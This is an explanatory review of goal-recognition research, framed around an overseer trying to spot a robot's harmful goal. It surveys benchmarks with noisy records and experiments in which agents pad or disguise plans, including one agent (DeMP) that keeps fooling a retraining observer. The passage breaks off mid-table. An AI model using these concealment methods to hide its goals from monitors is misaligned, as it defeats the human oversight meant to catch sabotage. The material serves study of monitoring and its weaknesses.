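Before the robot's first move on the hospital floor, H and B are equally likely to be its goal. If robots bound for H always step left and robots bound for B always step right, the first move gives 1 bit of information, enough to identify the goal. If each robot steps towards its own goal three times in four and away from it otherwise, the move gives 0.19 bits. If all robots step down, the move gives no information, and the observer can do no better than chance. The information cannot stay at zero for the whole trip, because a robot that reaches H must eventually make moves that a robot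 bound for B would not.

Strouse and colleagues train an agent to maximise its expected reward plus β times this information. A positive β encourages the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative β encourages it to hide the goal. The size of β determines how much reward the agent will give up to reveal or hide it.

In the first test, the agent had to reach one of two corners at the top of a 5-by-5 grid. With a negative β, it went up as far as it could before turning, which hid the goal without lengthening the route. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach it than when the first agent revealed it.

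In their other test, the agent could either collect a key that fitted only one door, which revealed its goal, or hide its goal by taking a longer route to a master key. When encouraged to hide its goal, it learned to use the master key in about half of the training runs. In those runs, the observing agent arrived first or tied much less than half the time, compared with nearly always when the first agent took the short route.

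Strouse and colleagues also mention that Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018) derived a trade-off between how late an agent reaches its goal and how well an adversary can predict that goal. The derivation assumes that all goals are about equally likely and that the agent cares only about reaching its own.

Mutual information between a robot's actions and its goal is an average over all goals, so it can be low even when an observer can identify every harmful plan. If 1% of plans are harmful, identifying all of them takes an average of only 0.08 bits per plan. Mutual information can also be high when actions reveal a lot about which harmless errand a robot is on but nothing about the rare harmful plan.

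### What the equilibria assume

Equilibrium models usually assume that both players know the rules of the game, including the possible goals, the payoffs and the accuracy of the sensors. But an overseer rarely knows what a plan's secretive author would gain from each goal, and no equilibrium strategy protects a target that the overseer left out of the model.

A max-min strategy guarantees its payoff even if the adversary behaves irrationally, as long as the rest of the model is correct. The inference that an attacker chose plan B over plan C has no such guarantee, because it depends on the attacker reasoning as the model predicts. Exact equilibria also don't account for players who learn from repeated contests.

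These models have mostly stayed small because a strategy must specify what to do after every possible history. Lisý and colleagues calculate that a game with 10 moves and five choices for each player has a tree with more than 10²⁰ nodes. They found a more compact representation, but the observer's part could still have nearly 10¹⁴ nodes, so they approximated the equilibrium by sampling. They had no full proof that their algorithm would converge to it.

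Ang and colleagues avoided much of this growth by ignoring the adversary's past moves, and ran many of their tests on 6-by-6 grids. Bernardini and colleagues kept the full history and used much larger maps, including a 256-by-256 grid of part of Shanghai. Their method approaches an equilibrium by having each player respond repeatedly to the other's past choices. To make this feasible, they considered at most about a thousand routes to each target, and both players knew these routes. On the hospital floor, an author who adds just two surplus moves to the trip to H has more than 7,000 possible routes.

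## Benchmark accuracy with missing and random spurious actions

Researchers have tested most recognisers on an easier problem than deception. The plans' authors hide nothing, but the records of their plans are incomplete or contain random errors. The standard test has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a starting state, a list of candidate goals and one true goal. A planner then writes a plan for the true goal.
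2. The researchers keep a random share of the plan's actions, often 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%, in their original order.
3. In some tests, they add random spurious actions to this record.
4. The recogniser receives the record but not the plan, and returns the goal or goals it ranks as most likely.

Accuracy is the share of problems in which the returned goals include the true one. Spread is the average number of goals returned, ideally 1. Both measures are needed because a recogniser could get perfect accuracy by always returning every candidate, which doesn't help identify the true goal, or ideal spread by always returning a single wrong goal.

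The landmark tests by Pereira and colleagues show a trade-off between accuracy and spread. In block-stacking problems with 20 candidate goals and 10% of the actions shown, returning only the goals with the highest completion score gave an accuracy of 40% and a spread of 1.05. Returning every goal within 0.2 of the highest score raised accuracy to 86% and the spread to 8.92. Nine goals picked at random from 20 would include the true one 45% of the time, so some of the extra accuracy is due to chance.

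A spread above 1 can be correct, because a partial record may fit several goals equally well. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a reference set of acceptable answers. A goal belongs to the set if it has a plan that fits the record and whose length, divided by that of the goal's shortest plan, is no greater than the same ratio for the hidden plan. In the paper's example, the hidden plan takes 7 actions to reach a goal that needs only 3. A second goal also needs only 3, but its shortest plan that fits the record takes 9, so it is not in the set.

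### The 2010 results

Ramírez and Geffner tested their cost-difference formula in six domains, without adding spurious actions. They used 15 problems for each combination of domain and share of actions shown. In the Block Words domain, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The table compares an optimal planner with a greedy one, which stops at the first plan it finds.

| Actions shown | Optimal planner: accuracy | Spread | Greedy planner: accuracy | Spread |
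| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 6.00 | 0% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 100% | 3.25 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.23 | 54% | 1.23 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.27 | 73% | 1.20 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.13 | 73% | 1.07 |

With the optimal planner, the recogniser always included the true goal among the words it returned. At 10%, an overseer who had to pick one of those words would have been right only about one time in six. The greedy version had a much lower spread at 10%, but all its answers were wrong. The formula subtracts one plan cost from another, so a planner that overestimates either cost can reverse the ranking.

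Block Words was unusually hard for the greedy planner. In a domain where a hacker attacks a set of servers, the greedy planner included the true goal in every problem, with a spread of 2.2 when 10% of the actions were shown and 1 when 50% or more were shown. Optimal planning also missed some goals in other domains. With 10% of the actions shown, its accuracy was 75% in a grid domain and 90% in a package-delivery domain. Optimal planning can miss the true goal even when the observed actions fit an optimal plan for it, because the formula favours any rival goal whose best plans all require those actions.

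Accuracy also depends on how long the planner is allowed to run. Pereira and colleagues reran the 2010 method on a larger set of block-stacking problems, with a different planner and a 20-minute limit. With 10% of the actions observed, the method returned an average of 11.4 of the 20 candidate goals, and these included the true goal only 41% of the time. Picking that many goals at random would include it 57% of the time. The average run reached the time limit, so the planner probably failed to finish many of its searches.

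### Two random actions in each record

*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, 2016) added two random observations to each record, which made up about 12% of the total on average. Pereira and colleagues used the same design and four domains. In Campus, the recogniser infers a student's activity from movements between buildings. Intrusion is the hacking domain, Kitchen involves preparing meals, and IPC-Grid has an agent that carries keys through a grid with locked squares.

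The table gives the accuracy that Pereira and colleagues found when the record included every action in the plan. The problem sets with and without spurious actions are not identical, so small differences in accuracy between them are weak evidence that spurious actions had an effect.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Landmark score: clean record | With two random actions | 2010 formula: clean record | With two random actions |
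| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus | 2 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 99% |
| Intrusion | 15 to 17 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPC-Grid | 8 to 9 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 10% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 73% |

A false observation can make the agent appear to have reached a goal's landmarks when it hasn't. This matters most when the record is short. Two actions make up more than a quarter of the average Campus record, but only an eighth of the average IPC-Grid record.

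The 2010 formula has a different weakness. It needs a plan that contains every recorded action, but a random action may not fit into any plan for a given goal. Sohrabi and colleagues assigned a very high cost in such cases, which pushes the goal's probability towards zero. In their IPC-Grid tests with a full record and two random observations, the formula gave all five candidate goals the same probability, yet they scored its accuracy as 0%, probably because every goal had tied near zero and they did not count such a tie as finding the true one.

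The Kitchen results show why spread, the average number of goals returned, matters. With 25% of the plan shown, the record contained 2.5 actions on average, two of them false. The landmark score that gives more weight to rare landmarks was 89% accurate, but it returned 2.55 of the three candidates on average, and a random choice of that size would be right 85% of the time. The simpler completion score was 11% accurate and returned 0.22 candidates on average, so it usually returned no goal.

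### Penalties for ignoring observations

Sohrabi and colleagues changed the planning problem so that a plan may leave observations unexplained at a price. A plan's total cost becomes

V = cost of its actions + b₁ × missing observations + b₂ × unexplained observations

A missing observation is one that the plan would have produced but the record lacks. A planner generates a sample of plans for all the candidate goals. Plans with a lower V get a higher probability, and each goal's probability is the sum of its plans' probabilities. In the tests, b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4.

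The hospital floor shows what this gains. Suppose a robot leaves (4,6) and the overseer has three sightings of it: at (1,6), at (1,2) and, because of a sensor error, at (8,2). A route to the restricted machine H through all three squares takes 24 moves, and a route to the charging point B takes 16. Either trip needs only 10, so the 2010 formula gives B a probability above 99.9%. If a plan can ignore the last sighting for 4, a trip to H costs only 14 and becomes the best explanation. (The penalty for missing observations is left out here, but including it gives the same ranking.)

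If the robot really walks from (1,2) to (8,2) and the overseer records all seven squares along the way, ignoring them would cost 28, so the best plan for H includes the detour and costs 24. The best plan for B costs 16, so B ranks first again. The penalties are low enough to dismiss one false sighting, but too high to dismiss a detour that the robot really makes.

Sohrabi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems in which the true goal was ranked most likely or given a probability above 5%. With random observations added, coverage was 79% for a version that sampled 50 deliberately varied plans, 46% for one that sampled the 1,000 lowest-cost plans, and 35% for the 2010 formula. Coverage is a lenient measure, but the version with varied plans also gave the true goal a higher average probability, 0.42 against 0.26 for the 2010 formula.

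The gain varied by domain. With a full Kitchen record, the version with varied plans ranked the true goal first in 86% of problems, with or without random observations, while random observations cut the 2010 formula's accuracy from 86% to 14%. But the researchers had altered this domain so that agents could not pick up things they did not need, a restriction real robots do not have, and the 2010 formula could not account for unnecessary pick-ups. In Campus with random observations, the version with varied plans reached only 53%, little better than guessing between two goals, while the 2010 formula reached 98%. On clean IPC-Grid records, it reached 38% against the 2010 formula's 81%, so tolerating errors can reduce accuracy when the record contains none.

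### Linear programming

*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) computes a lower bound on the cost of a plan for each candidate goal by solving a linear program, instead of searching for complete plans. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose constraints are all linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the number of times each action occurs, and the program minimises their total cost subject to the constraints. For instance, if every plan for a goal must use at least one of three actions, their counts must add up to at least 1. Other constraints account for the observed actions. The result is a lower bound because the program leaves out the order of the actions and allows fractional counts.

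The paper reports higher accuracy and lower spread than earlier methods on a large data set with clean, partial and noisy records. It also suggests relaxing the constraints on observations according to an estimate of how many observations are false. The 2024 version by Meneguzzi and colleagues adds the assumed maximum noise level, ε, to the definition of the recognition problem. It adds constraints that raise the estimated costs of wrong goals more than those of goals in the reference set, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

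An overseer who chooses ε needs a rough estimate of how often the sensors fail. Past readings can provide this for a camera or a door sensor, but they are little help in predicting how many unnecessary actions the next author will put in a plan.

### Skipping observations that do not fit

*Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* (Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2023) describes a method that rebuilds the whole sequence of states for each candidate goal. If one action can lead from the last state to the next observed state, the method accepts the observation. If not, it predicts the states in between using a neural network trained on earlier plans, a planning estimate of the remaining distance, or both. When it can reach a later observation by valid steps without passing through the current one, it treats the current one as false and skips it. It then chooses the goal whose rebuilt sequence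 includes the most observations, breaking ties in favor of the shortest sequence.

The tests used block stacking, package delivery and two puzzles presented as images, with six candidate goals in each problem. False observations replaced correct ones with a probability of 10% or 20%, so each error also removed real evidence. The score is precision, the number of correct answers divided by the number of goals returned. The table compares the version that uses both kinds of prediction with the 2009 method.

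| Domain | Combined method: no noise | 10% | 20% | 2009 method: no noise | 10% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Logistics | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Lights-Out puzzle | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

These are the strongest results on plans with random errors among the methods described here. But each domain had only 20 test plans, and a few scores rise as noise increases, so small differences are probably due to chance. The 2009 method's scores on the puzzles are close to 0.17, the precision a recogniser would get by always returning all six goals.

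The neural network also needs earlier plans from the same domain. In Blocks, the version without the network scored 0.80 on clean records and 0.63 with 20% noise. Much of the robustness there therefore comes from information about typical plans.

The skipping rule would not catch padding in a complete record, because the robot really takes every padded step and each observed state follows from the one before it.

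### Allowing for irrelevant actions in a task hierarchy

Some planning models describe tasks as a hierarchy, in which "make soup" breaks down into chopping an onion, heating a pot and so on. An older recogniser for such models rejects a goal if the hierarchy cannot account for every observed action. If a cook making soup also picks up a plate that the recipe does not mention, the recogniser rules out soup as the goal.

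*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, April 2026) proposes giving irrelevant actions a low probability instead of zero. In its model, the agent breaks the goal into basic actions, then puts them in an order that works, and irrelevant actions can enter at this second step. The observer then sees some or all of the actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a goal keeps a positive probability as long as some plan for it, including any irrelevant actions, contains the whole record of observed actions. They also argue that each added irrelevant action lowers the likelihood of the record under that goal.

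The first guarantee requires a planner that can insert irrelevant actions and always finds a plan if one exists. Zhang and colleagues had no such planner, so they could not test this part of the method. They altered one cooking record, whose true goal was spaghetti carbonara, to see how the older recogniser would fail. After they added one action, putting milk in another container, the recogniser returned both carbonara and vanilla pudding as goals. When they instead added spaghetti to a third container, it found no explanation.

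The pudding error is close to what someone padding a plan would want, because a single surplus action created a false goal. The recogniser still named carbonara, but an overseer could easily waste time investigating the pudding.

The main tests used records without irrelevant actions. In a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals, the new method ranked the true meal first in 44% of problems after 40% of the actions, compared with 33% for the older recogniser. After 80% of the actions, the older recogniser did better, with 92% compared with 80%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the test plans, which were all as short as possible, as the older method assumes. Their model allows for less efficient agents.

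### Data sets built with one planner

Most of these tests share a weakness in that their plans were generated by planners, which tend to favor certain plans over others. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, February 2026) points out that the common data sets come from planners that search in similar ways, and that these data sets do not test several plans for the same goal. Another agent might reach the same goal by a different plan, even an equally short one.

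The experiment measured how many of five generated plans for each goal a landmark recogniser solved. In one block-stacking example with half the actions shown, it found the right goal for only one of the five plans. The table gives the share of returned goals that were correct when the recogniser had to solve one, three or all five plans to get credit for a goal.

| Actions shown | At least one plan | At least three | All five |
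| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Part of this drop comes from the stricter scoring. A recogniser with an independent 80% chance on each plan would solve all five only 33% of the time, even if planners had no habits. On the older data, the recogniser's accuracy was 85% with 10% of actions observed and 95% with 50%. On the new data, which required success on all five plans, it was 76% and 91%. These figures count every wrong candidate that the recogniser leaves out as a success, so they look higher than accuracy as other papers report it. Naming one wrong goal out of 20 candidates still scores 90%, because the recogniser correctly leaves out the other 18 wrong ones.

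The results therefore do not isolate planner bias, and they cover only one recogniser. They do show that when much of the record is missing, the recogniser's success on one plan is weak evidence that it will succeed on another plan for the same goal. This is a serious problem for an overseer, because someone hiding their purpose has no reason to write the plan a standard planner would.

### From random errors to chosen padding

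Sohrabi and colleagues list deliberate obfuscation by malware, faulty sensors and agents' mistakes as causes of unreliable observations, but the extra actions they tested were all random. The benchmarks still measure whether a recogniser can identify the true goal when some recorded actions are irrelevant to it, which an overseer must also do when a plan is padded.

Unlike padding chosen by an adversary, random spurious actions rarely all support the same false goal. If there are 19 false goals and two random actions each support one of them, they will support the same one only about one time in 19.

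Random errors are in one respect harder for a recogniser to handle than padding, because they can produce a record that no real plan could contain. This probably explains the 2010 formula's 10% accuracy in IPC-Grid. An accurate record of a padded plan always fits at least one plan for the true goal, the padded plan itself. The IPC-Grid result is therefore weak evidence of how the formula would cope with padding. The formula's 99% accuracy in Campus also does not show that it would resist padding that an author had chosen to mislead it.

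## Experiments with plans built to mislead the observer

In deception experiments, the record of actions is complete and accurate, but a planner has chosen the actions so that a recogniser ranks the true goal low for as long as possible. Researchers usually present this work as a way to protect privacy from the observer. For an overseer, the same results measure how badly a recogniser performs when someone chooses the padding to defeat it. In nearly all the experiments, the observer watches the plan as it runs, so they mostly measure how late the true goal becomes clear.

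### Routes across game maps

In 2017 Masters and Sardina tested the 2010 cost-difference formula on their routes across video-game maps. Each problem had four candidate destinations, and the deceiver knew the formula. Masters and Sardina cut each route off at the radius of maximum probability and checked at intervals before that point whether the route was still deceptive.

Even the shortest routes, which were not planned to deceive, were often deceptive by this test. The true goal was tied with or behind another goal on 78% of them a tenth of the way to the radius, 40% at the halfway point and 12% just before the radius. Two simple methods of staying ambiguous produced routes about 14% longer than the shortest ones, and between 62% and 92% of those routes were deceptive, depending on the check. The routes planned to be deceptive throughout were deceptive at every check.

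That perfect score was guaranteed, because the planner rejected every step at which the observer's formula would have ranked the true goal first. The informative result is the plans' extra cost of 15%, which measures how much complete deception added when the deceiver knew the observer's formula.

Routes that first visited a false destination, the longest kind, were also deceptive at every check. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would recognise this deception sooner than the formula would reveal it, because a traveller who reaches a place and keeps going evidently wanted something else. If a robot on the hospital floor visits the charging point B and then heads along the bottom row towards the restricted machine H, the position-only formula still gives B a probability of 0.88 at (5,0), three moves after the robot leaves B. An observer who ruled out B once the robot left it would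 identify H as the goal at (7,0), with seven moves left instead of three. This rule would wrongly exclude B if the robot had only overshot its charger, but it is very easy to add.

### Plans that involve objects

In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to a grid with keys and locked squares, block stacking, and package delivery by truck and plane. Each domain had ten problems, each with three candidate goals. The deceiver knew the domain and the candidate goals but did not use the recogniser's formula.

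Two recognisers re-ranked the possible goals after every action. The first, Mirroring, divides the cost of the best plan that reaches a goal and includes the observed actions by the cost of the optimal plan for that goal. The second combines Mirroring with landmarks. The table gives the average share of each plan during which the true goal did not rank first. The deceptive plans in the table head for the false goal nearest the true one before turning to the true goal.

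| Domain | Honest plan: cost | Mirroring wrong | With landmarks | Deceptive plan: cost | Mirroring wrong | With landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with keys | 6.8 | 72% | 31% | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Block stacking | 8.0 | 54% | 33% | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Package delivery | 13.7 | 44% | 40% | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

An observer picking one of three goals at random would be wrong 67% of the time. Mirroring did no better than this on honest grid plans, so deception accounts for less of its 92% error rate on deceptive ones than it might seem. The effect of deception is clearer in package delivery, where the true goal ranked first for roughly 8 steps of a 14-step honest plan but only about 2 steps of a 21-step deceptive one. On deceptive plans, both recognisers did worse than random guessing in every domain, which would rarely happen if their errors were random. Using landmarks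 greatly reduced the error on honest grid plans but barely helped on deceptive ones.

These plans were 55% longer than honest plans in package delivery and over twice as long in the other two domains. Price and colleagues found that longer plans generally deceived more, but the kind of padding also mattered. In block stacking, another of their methods began with the landmarks that most candidate goals share. Its plans averaged 17.2 actions, almost as many as those in the table, but the nine surplus actions did not point to a particular false goal. The landmark recogniser was wrong for only 37% of each plan, compared with 33% for honest plans.

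Small amounts of padding also did little in package delivery. One method padded its plans by 11% and raised the landmark recogniser's error only from 40% to 44%, and with ten problems that difference could easily be chance. A tight limit on surplus actions may therefore protect an overseer better in tasks with objects than on open ground, where 15% padding was enough to deceive the observer completely. The comparison is rough, though, because the deceiver on open ground also knew the observer's formula.

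### Learned behaviour and uncertain travel times

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to behave from rewards. Their deceptive agents had no explicit model of the observer. They tested the agents on 40 navigation layouts with three or five candidate goals and on maps from the game Pac-Man, using a standard cost-based recogniser as the automated observer.

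With an honest agent, the true goal's probability was on average 0.24 higher than the strongest false goal's. This lead shrank to 0.16 with an agent that favoured ambiguous moves and to 0.01 with one that favoured irrational moves. The irrational agent's routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest agent's. In every setting, the true goal became easier to identify as the route went on.

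Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people, who each saw 38 partly completed routes and knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. Their accuracy was lower than the algorithm's, even on honest routes, and close to chance when they had seen a quarter of the route. Early on, they tended to think that an honest agent was heading for a false goal, presumably because they expected a trick. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from people's difficulty in judging distances on a map.

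*Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) covers moves with uncertain outcomes, as when traffic delays a car. The deceiver knows how the observer converts routes into probabilities for each goal, including how much inefficiency the observer expects, which plays the role of β in the cost-based formulas. In the paper's grid example, an observer that expected very inefficient behaviour learned nothing from the route, so no route could mislead it and the deceptive planner took the shortest one.

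Their case study used real travel speeds from Manhattan. When the car had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 80%, the planner chose a shortest route. When the limit was 40 minutes, the car first drove towards a false destination. An overseer can therefore prevent this kind of feint by setting a tight deadline, as the 10-move limit does on the hospital floor.

Savas and colleagues also showed routes to 320 people in a study with two candidate goals. Their method produced wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route did, and people still guessed wrong after seeing half the route. In another study, with 240 people and four candidate goals, it misled people more than an older method that visits the false goal nearest the true one. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the older method produced an ordinary shortest route in this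 layout.

### Neural-network observers

A neural network can learn to recognise goals from example routes, without a formula for scoring them. Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) tested one in *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, using a simulated vehicle that cannot turn sharply and has five possible destinations. The observer was a recurrent neural network, which reads positions one at a time and retains information from earlier ones. It was trained on 40,000 near-optimal routes across the same map, with no examples of deception.

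The deceiver could not query the observer's network, so it trained a stand-in with the same design on a separate set of 40,000 routes. It then planned routes by weighing their length against the errors they caused in the stand-in.

| Routes | Observer's average accuracy | Extra length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-optimal | 46% | Baseline |
| Deceptive, leaning towards a false goal | 10% | Up to 16% |
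| Near-optimal, large drone map | 47% | Baseline |
| Deceptive, large drone map | 19% | 29% |

On the smaller maps, the observer was right half as often as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time with five destinations. A planner that wandered at random made routes 40% longer and deceived the network less. As in block stacking, misleading steps reduced the observer's accuracy more than a larger number of aimless ones.

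Nichols and colleagues then used the observer's predictions to direct a pursuer, which headed for whichever destination the network currently ranked first and tried to get there before the vehicle. The vehicle won 52.8% of the races on near-optimal routes and 75.4% on deceptive ones.

Keeping a recogniser secret therefore offers limited protection. The stand-in worked because an adversary could guess the recogniser's design and had similar data to train on. A recogniser trained on private records, or combined with recognisers of different kinds, would be harder to imitate, though this experiment tested neither defence.

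### An observer that retrains after every episode

Each of these observers met its deceiver without learning from the encounter. In 2017, Masters and Sardina had already suggested that an observer who saw the same deceiver several times would adapt. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, staged that contest over 400 episodes, published in May 2026. Every episode follows the same protocol:

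1. The agent travels across a grid to its true goal, one of five candidates.
2. The observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigns a probability to each candidate.
3. After the episode, the agent receives those probabilities and can adjust its behaviour.
4. The observer receives the complete route and the true goal, and retrains on them.

The observer is again a recurrent neural network that takes only positions as input. Before the contest it is trained on shortest routes, so it can already recognise goals to some extent but has not been trained on deceptive routes. Cao and colleagues ran the contest on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, and repeated it 100 times with different random seeds.

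The experiments compared five agents. One travels without trying to deceive the observer. Two use published methods for deceiving an observer in a single encounter, including the ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues. A fourth adjusts after each episode to the observer's latest prediction. The fifth, called DeMP, also adjusts to how the observer's predictions change over several episodes.

The ambiguity method did fairly well at first because the observer had seen only honest routes. The probability that the observer gave to the true goal then rose steadily for every agent except DeMP, which kept it lowest throughout on both grids. By the final episode, the observer identified the other agents' goals early in the route, while DeMP kept the true goal's probability low for most of the way. DeMP's routes were slightly longer than those of the other agents.

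The fixed methods failed because an observer who is repeatedly told the true goal learns which detour is used for each goal. The padding can then reveal the goal early in the route. This works like rerunning a known concealment method, except that the observer learns the pattern from examples and doesn't need a copy of the deceiver's program.

The agent that adjusted after each episode still could not escape, because it prepared for the observer it had just met and then faced one that had retrained. Its routes also stayed similar. DeMP's routes spread into new groups as the contest went on, so the observer had no stable pattern to learn.

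In a pursuit test, a learning observer improved even against DeMP, the best deceiver. Cao and colleagues took the agents and observers as they stood after 50, 200 and 400 episodes, and added a pursuer that headed for the goal the observer ranked first. The capture rate rose with experience for every agent, though DeMP's was always the lowest and rose most slowly.

Cao and colleagues attribute DeMP's success to anticipation, meaning that it prepares for the observer's next update. Their proof covers the simplest case, in which DeMP revises its starting behaviour after every episode. But in the experiments, DeMP did about as badly in that case as the agent that merely reacts, and it did better when it revised only after several episodes. The experiments also used an approximation that omits some terms of the full calculation. Anticipation may be the cause, but much of the result could instead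 come from the greater variety of DeMP's routes.

The paper is also unclear about whether the true goal changed between episodes. It describes the goal as chosen at random for each episode, but also describes picking one of five combinations of start and goal at the beginning of an experiment. If the combination stayed the same for all 400 episodes, the observer could have improved partly by learning which goal kept coming up. That would make the fixed methods' decline look too steep.

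The observer also made only one small update after each episode, using just the latest route. An overseer could retrain on all past plans, so the observer would keep learning from DeMP's older routes. DeMP also relied on seeing the observer's probabilities after every episode. An overseer need not reveal them, and a plan's author who learns only whether it passed would have much less information.

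### Deception when the observer can intervene

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an overseer cares most about mistakes that lead to the wrong action. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, measure deception by its effect on an observer who can block part of the map. The observer chooses the intervention that it expects to cost the agent most. The value of its belief is

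V(b) = the largest value, over all interventions i, of Σ b(G) · J(i, G)

Here b(G) is the probability the observer assigns to goal G, J(i, G) is the cost of reaching G after intervention i, and the sum runs over the candidate goals.

Suppose the overseer on the hospital floor can lock one of two doors before the robot leaves. Either goal is 10 moves away. Locking the west door adds 6 moves to a trip to H, locking the east door adds 6 moves to a trip to B, and neither affects the other trip. If the overseer gives H a probability of 0.3, the expected costs are

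- West door: 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8
- East door: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 16 = 14.2

The overseer locks the east door, and a robot bound for H arrives in 10 moves, the same number it would need if nobody were watching. If the overseer had given H a probability of 0.6, it would have locked the west door and the trip would have taken 16 moves. A probability of 0.95 would have had the same effect. The overseer's choice depends only on whether the probability of H is above 0.5, so a deceiver needs only enough padding to keep it below that.

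Suttle and colleagues tested the idea on two small grids. The observer expected fairly efficient routes, and the deceiver knew both the observer's model and which places the observer could block. Agents using older planning methods sometimes made detours towards goals that the observer could not block, which lengthened their routes without affecting the observer's choice.

The results depended heavily on when the observer intervened. Each grid had what the paper calls a critical deception window, a period when the observer's belief changes sharply with the agent's position and a blocked square can still add a large cost. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 on one grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. When the observer intervened within it, agents that planned around the value of the observer's belief generally had lower total costs than those that just exaggerated towards a false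 goal. They also did at least about as well as agents that prepared for the worst possible intervention. Outside the window, the results were mixed.

An overseer watching robots live in a building could look for the same chance to intervene, in places where the ranking tends to change while locking a door would still help. Extra sensors and checks would be most useful there. An overseer who has the written plan can reject it before the robots get there.

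### Whether the observer expected deception

Almost none of the automated observers allowed for deception. The recognisers tested by Masters and Sardina, Price and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all assumed that the agent was acting efficiently, as did the network that Nichols and colleagues trained on near-optimal routes. The observers modelled by Savas and colleagues and by Suttle and colleagues allowed for some inefficiency, but treated it as carelessness rather than a possible attempt to mislead. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) still models the adversary as a passive observer who assumes that agents follow an optimal path.

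The people whom Liu and colleagues warned expected deception, and the network in the repeated contest learned about it from experience. Cao and colleagues did not train a network on deceptive routes before the contest began. Liu and colleagues knew of one recogniser that accounts for irrational behaviour, Masters and Sardina's, but did not use it as a judge because one of their own deceptive methods was based on it.

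The high error rates therefore describe unsuspecting observers. An automated observer that started out suspicious might do much better, or it might wrongly suspect honest robots, as the warned participants did. Their mistakes show why false alarms should be measured too. These experiments largely leave them out because they score the observer on finding the true goal and include no harmless users.

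### From test grids to padded robot plans

Padding does more harm when it supports a false goal than when there is simply a lot of it. Of the findings, this is the most likely to hold for real robots. It appeared with a landmark recogniser in block stacking and with a neural network on open ground, as the cost-based formulas predict.

The measured plan costs transfer less well. The increases of around 15% come from movement across open maps, where many routes are nearly as short as the best one. Tasks with objects have fewer alternatives, and their strongly deceptive plans had costs 55% to 121% higher. In block stacking, these plans needed almost ten extra actions, and a real robot could fail at any of them.

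How long an observer takes to recognise the goal matters mainly when they are watching the actions live. An overseer who has the written plan already knows how it ends, and needs to know which of its results the plan's author wanted. None of these experiments measured how well an observer could identify the intended results.

All the tests also gave the observer a list of two to five candidate goals that included the true one, so they don't show how well an observer would do if the true goal were missing. A longer list gives the plan's author more false goals to steer towards. Liu and colleagues found that their deceptive agents misled people more effectively with five candidates than with three.

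The learning observer needed to be told the true goal 400 times to make its progress. An overseer would rarely have this feedback, because successful deceptions may never be discovered. The overseer could pay people to write padded plans with known goals and train the network on those. But the network would then learn those writers' habits, and the contest with DeMP suggests that it would take longest to learn to recognise an author who keeps changing habits.

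## Experiments with people and language models as observers

In nearly all the deception experiments with software observers, the observer assumed that the agent was not trying to deceive it. A person who expects a trick may infer the agent's goal more accurately, as may a language model that can use information about what kitchens, hospitals and tools are for.

### People on the lookout for sabotage

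The study that supplied the hospital example tested people in the overseer's role. Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people online and showed each of them 15 videos of agents at work, which gave 430 valid trials. The videos were set in the hospital, in a warehouse where robots push boxes, and in a delivery network where trucks and planes carry chemicals. Each setting included five kinds of behaviour:

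- Direct and harmless: the agent follows an optimal plan to a safe goal.
- Direct and dangerous: the agent follows an optimal plan to a dangerous goal, such as touching an MRI machine.
- Ambiguous: on its way to a dangerous goal, the agent keeps some safe goal about equally probable for as long as it can.
- Deceptive: the agent repeatedly breaks off its approach to a dangerous goal and heads for a random place that is not a goal.
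- Loitering: the agent goes straight to the dangerous goal's radius of maximum probability, moves about there at random, and then finishes.

The researchers told viewers that the hospital and warehouse robots knew people were watching, and that someone might have manipulated some of the robots into sabotage or theft. A viewer could press "Suspicious", which alerted security and unlocked a "Stop" button, or "Safe", which ended the video. Viewers could not undo a press.

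| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Steps before flagging | Steps from flagging to stopping | Steps from nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, harmless | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
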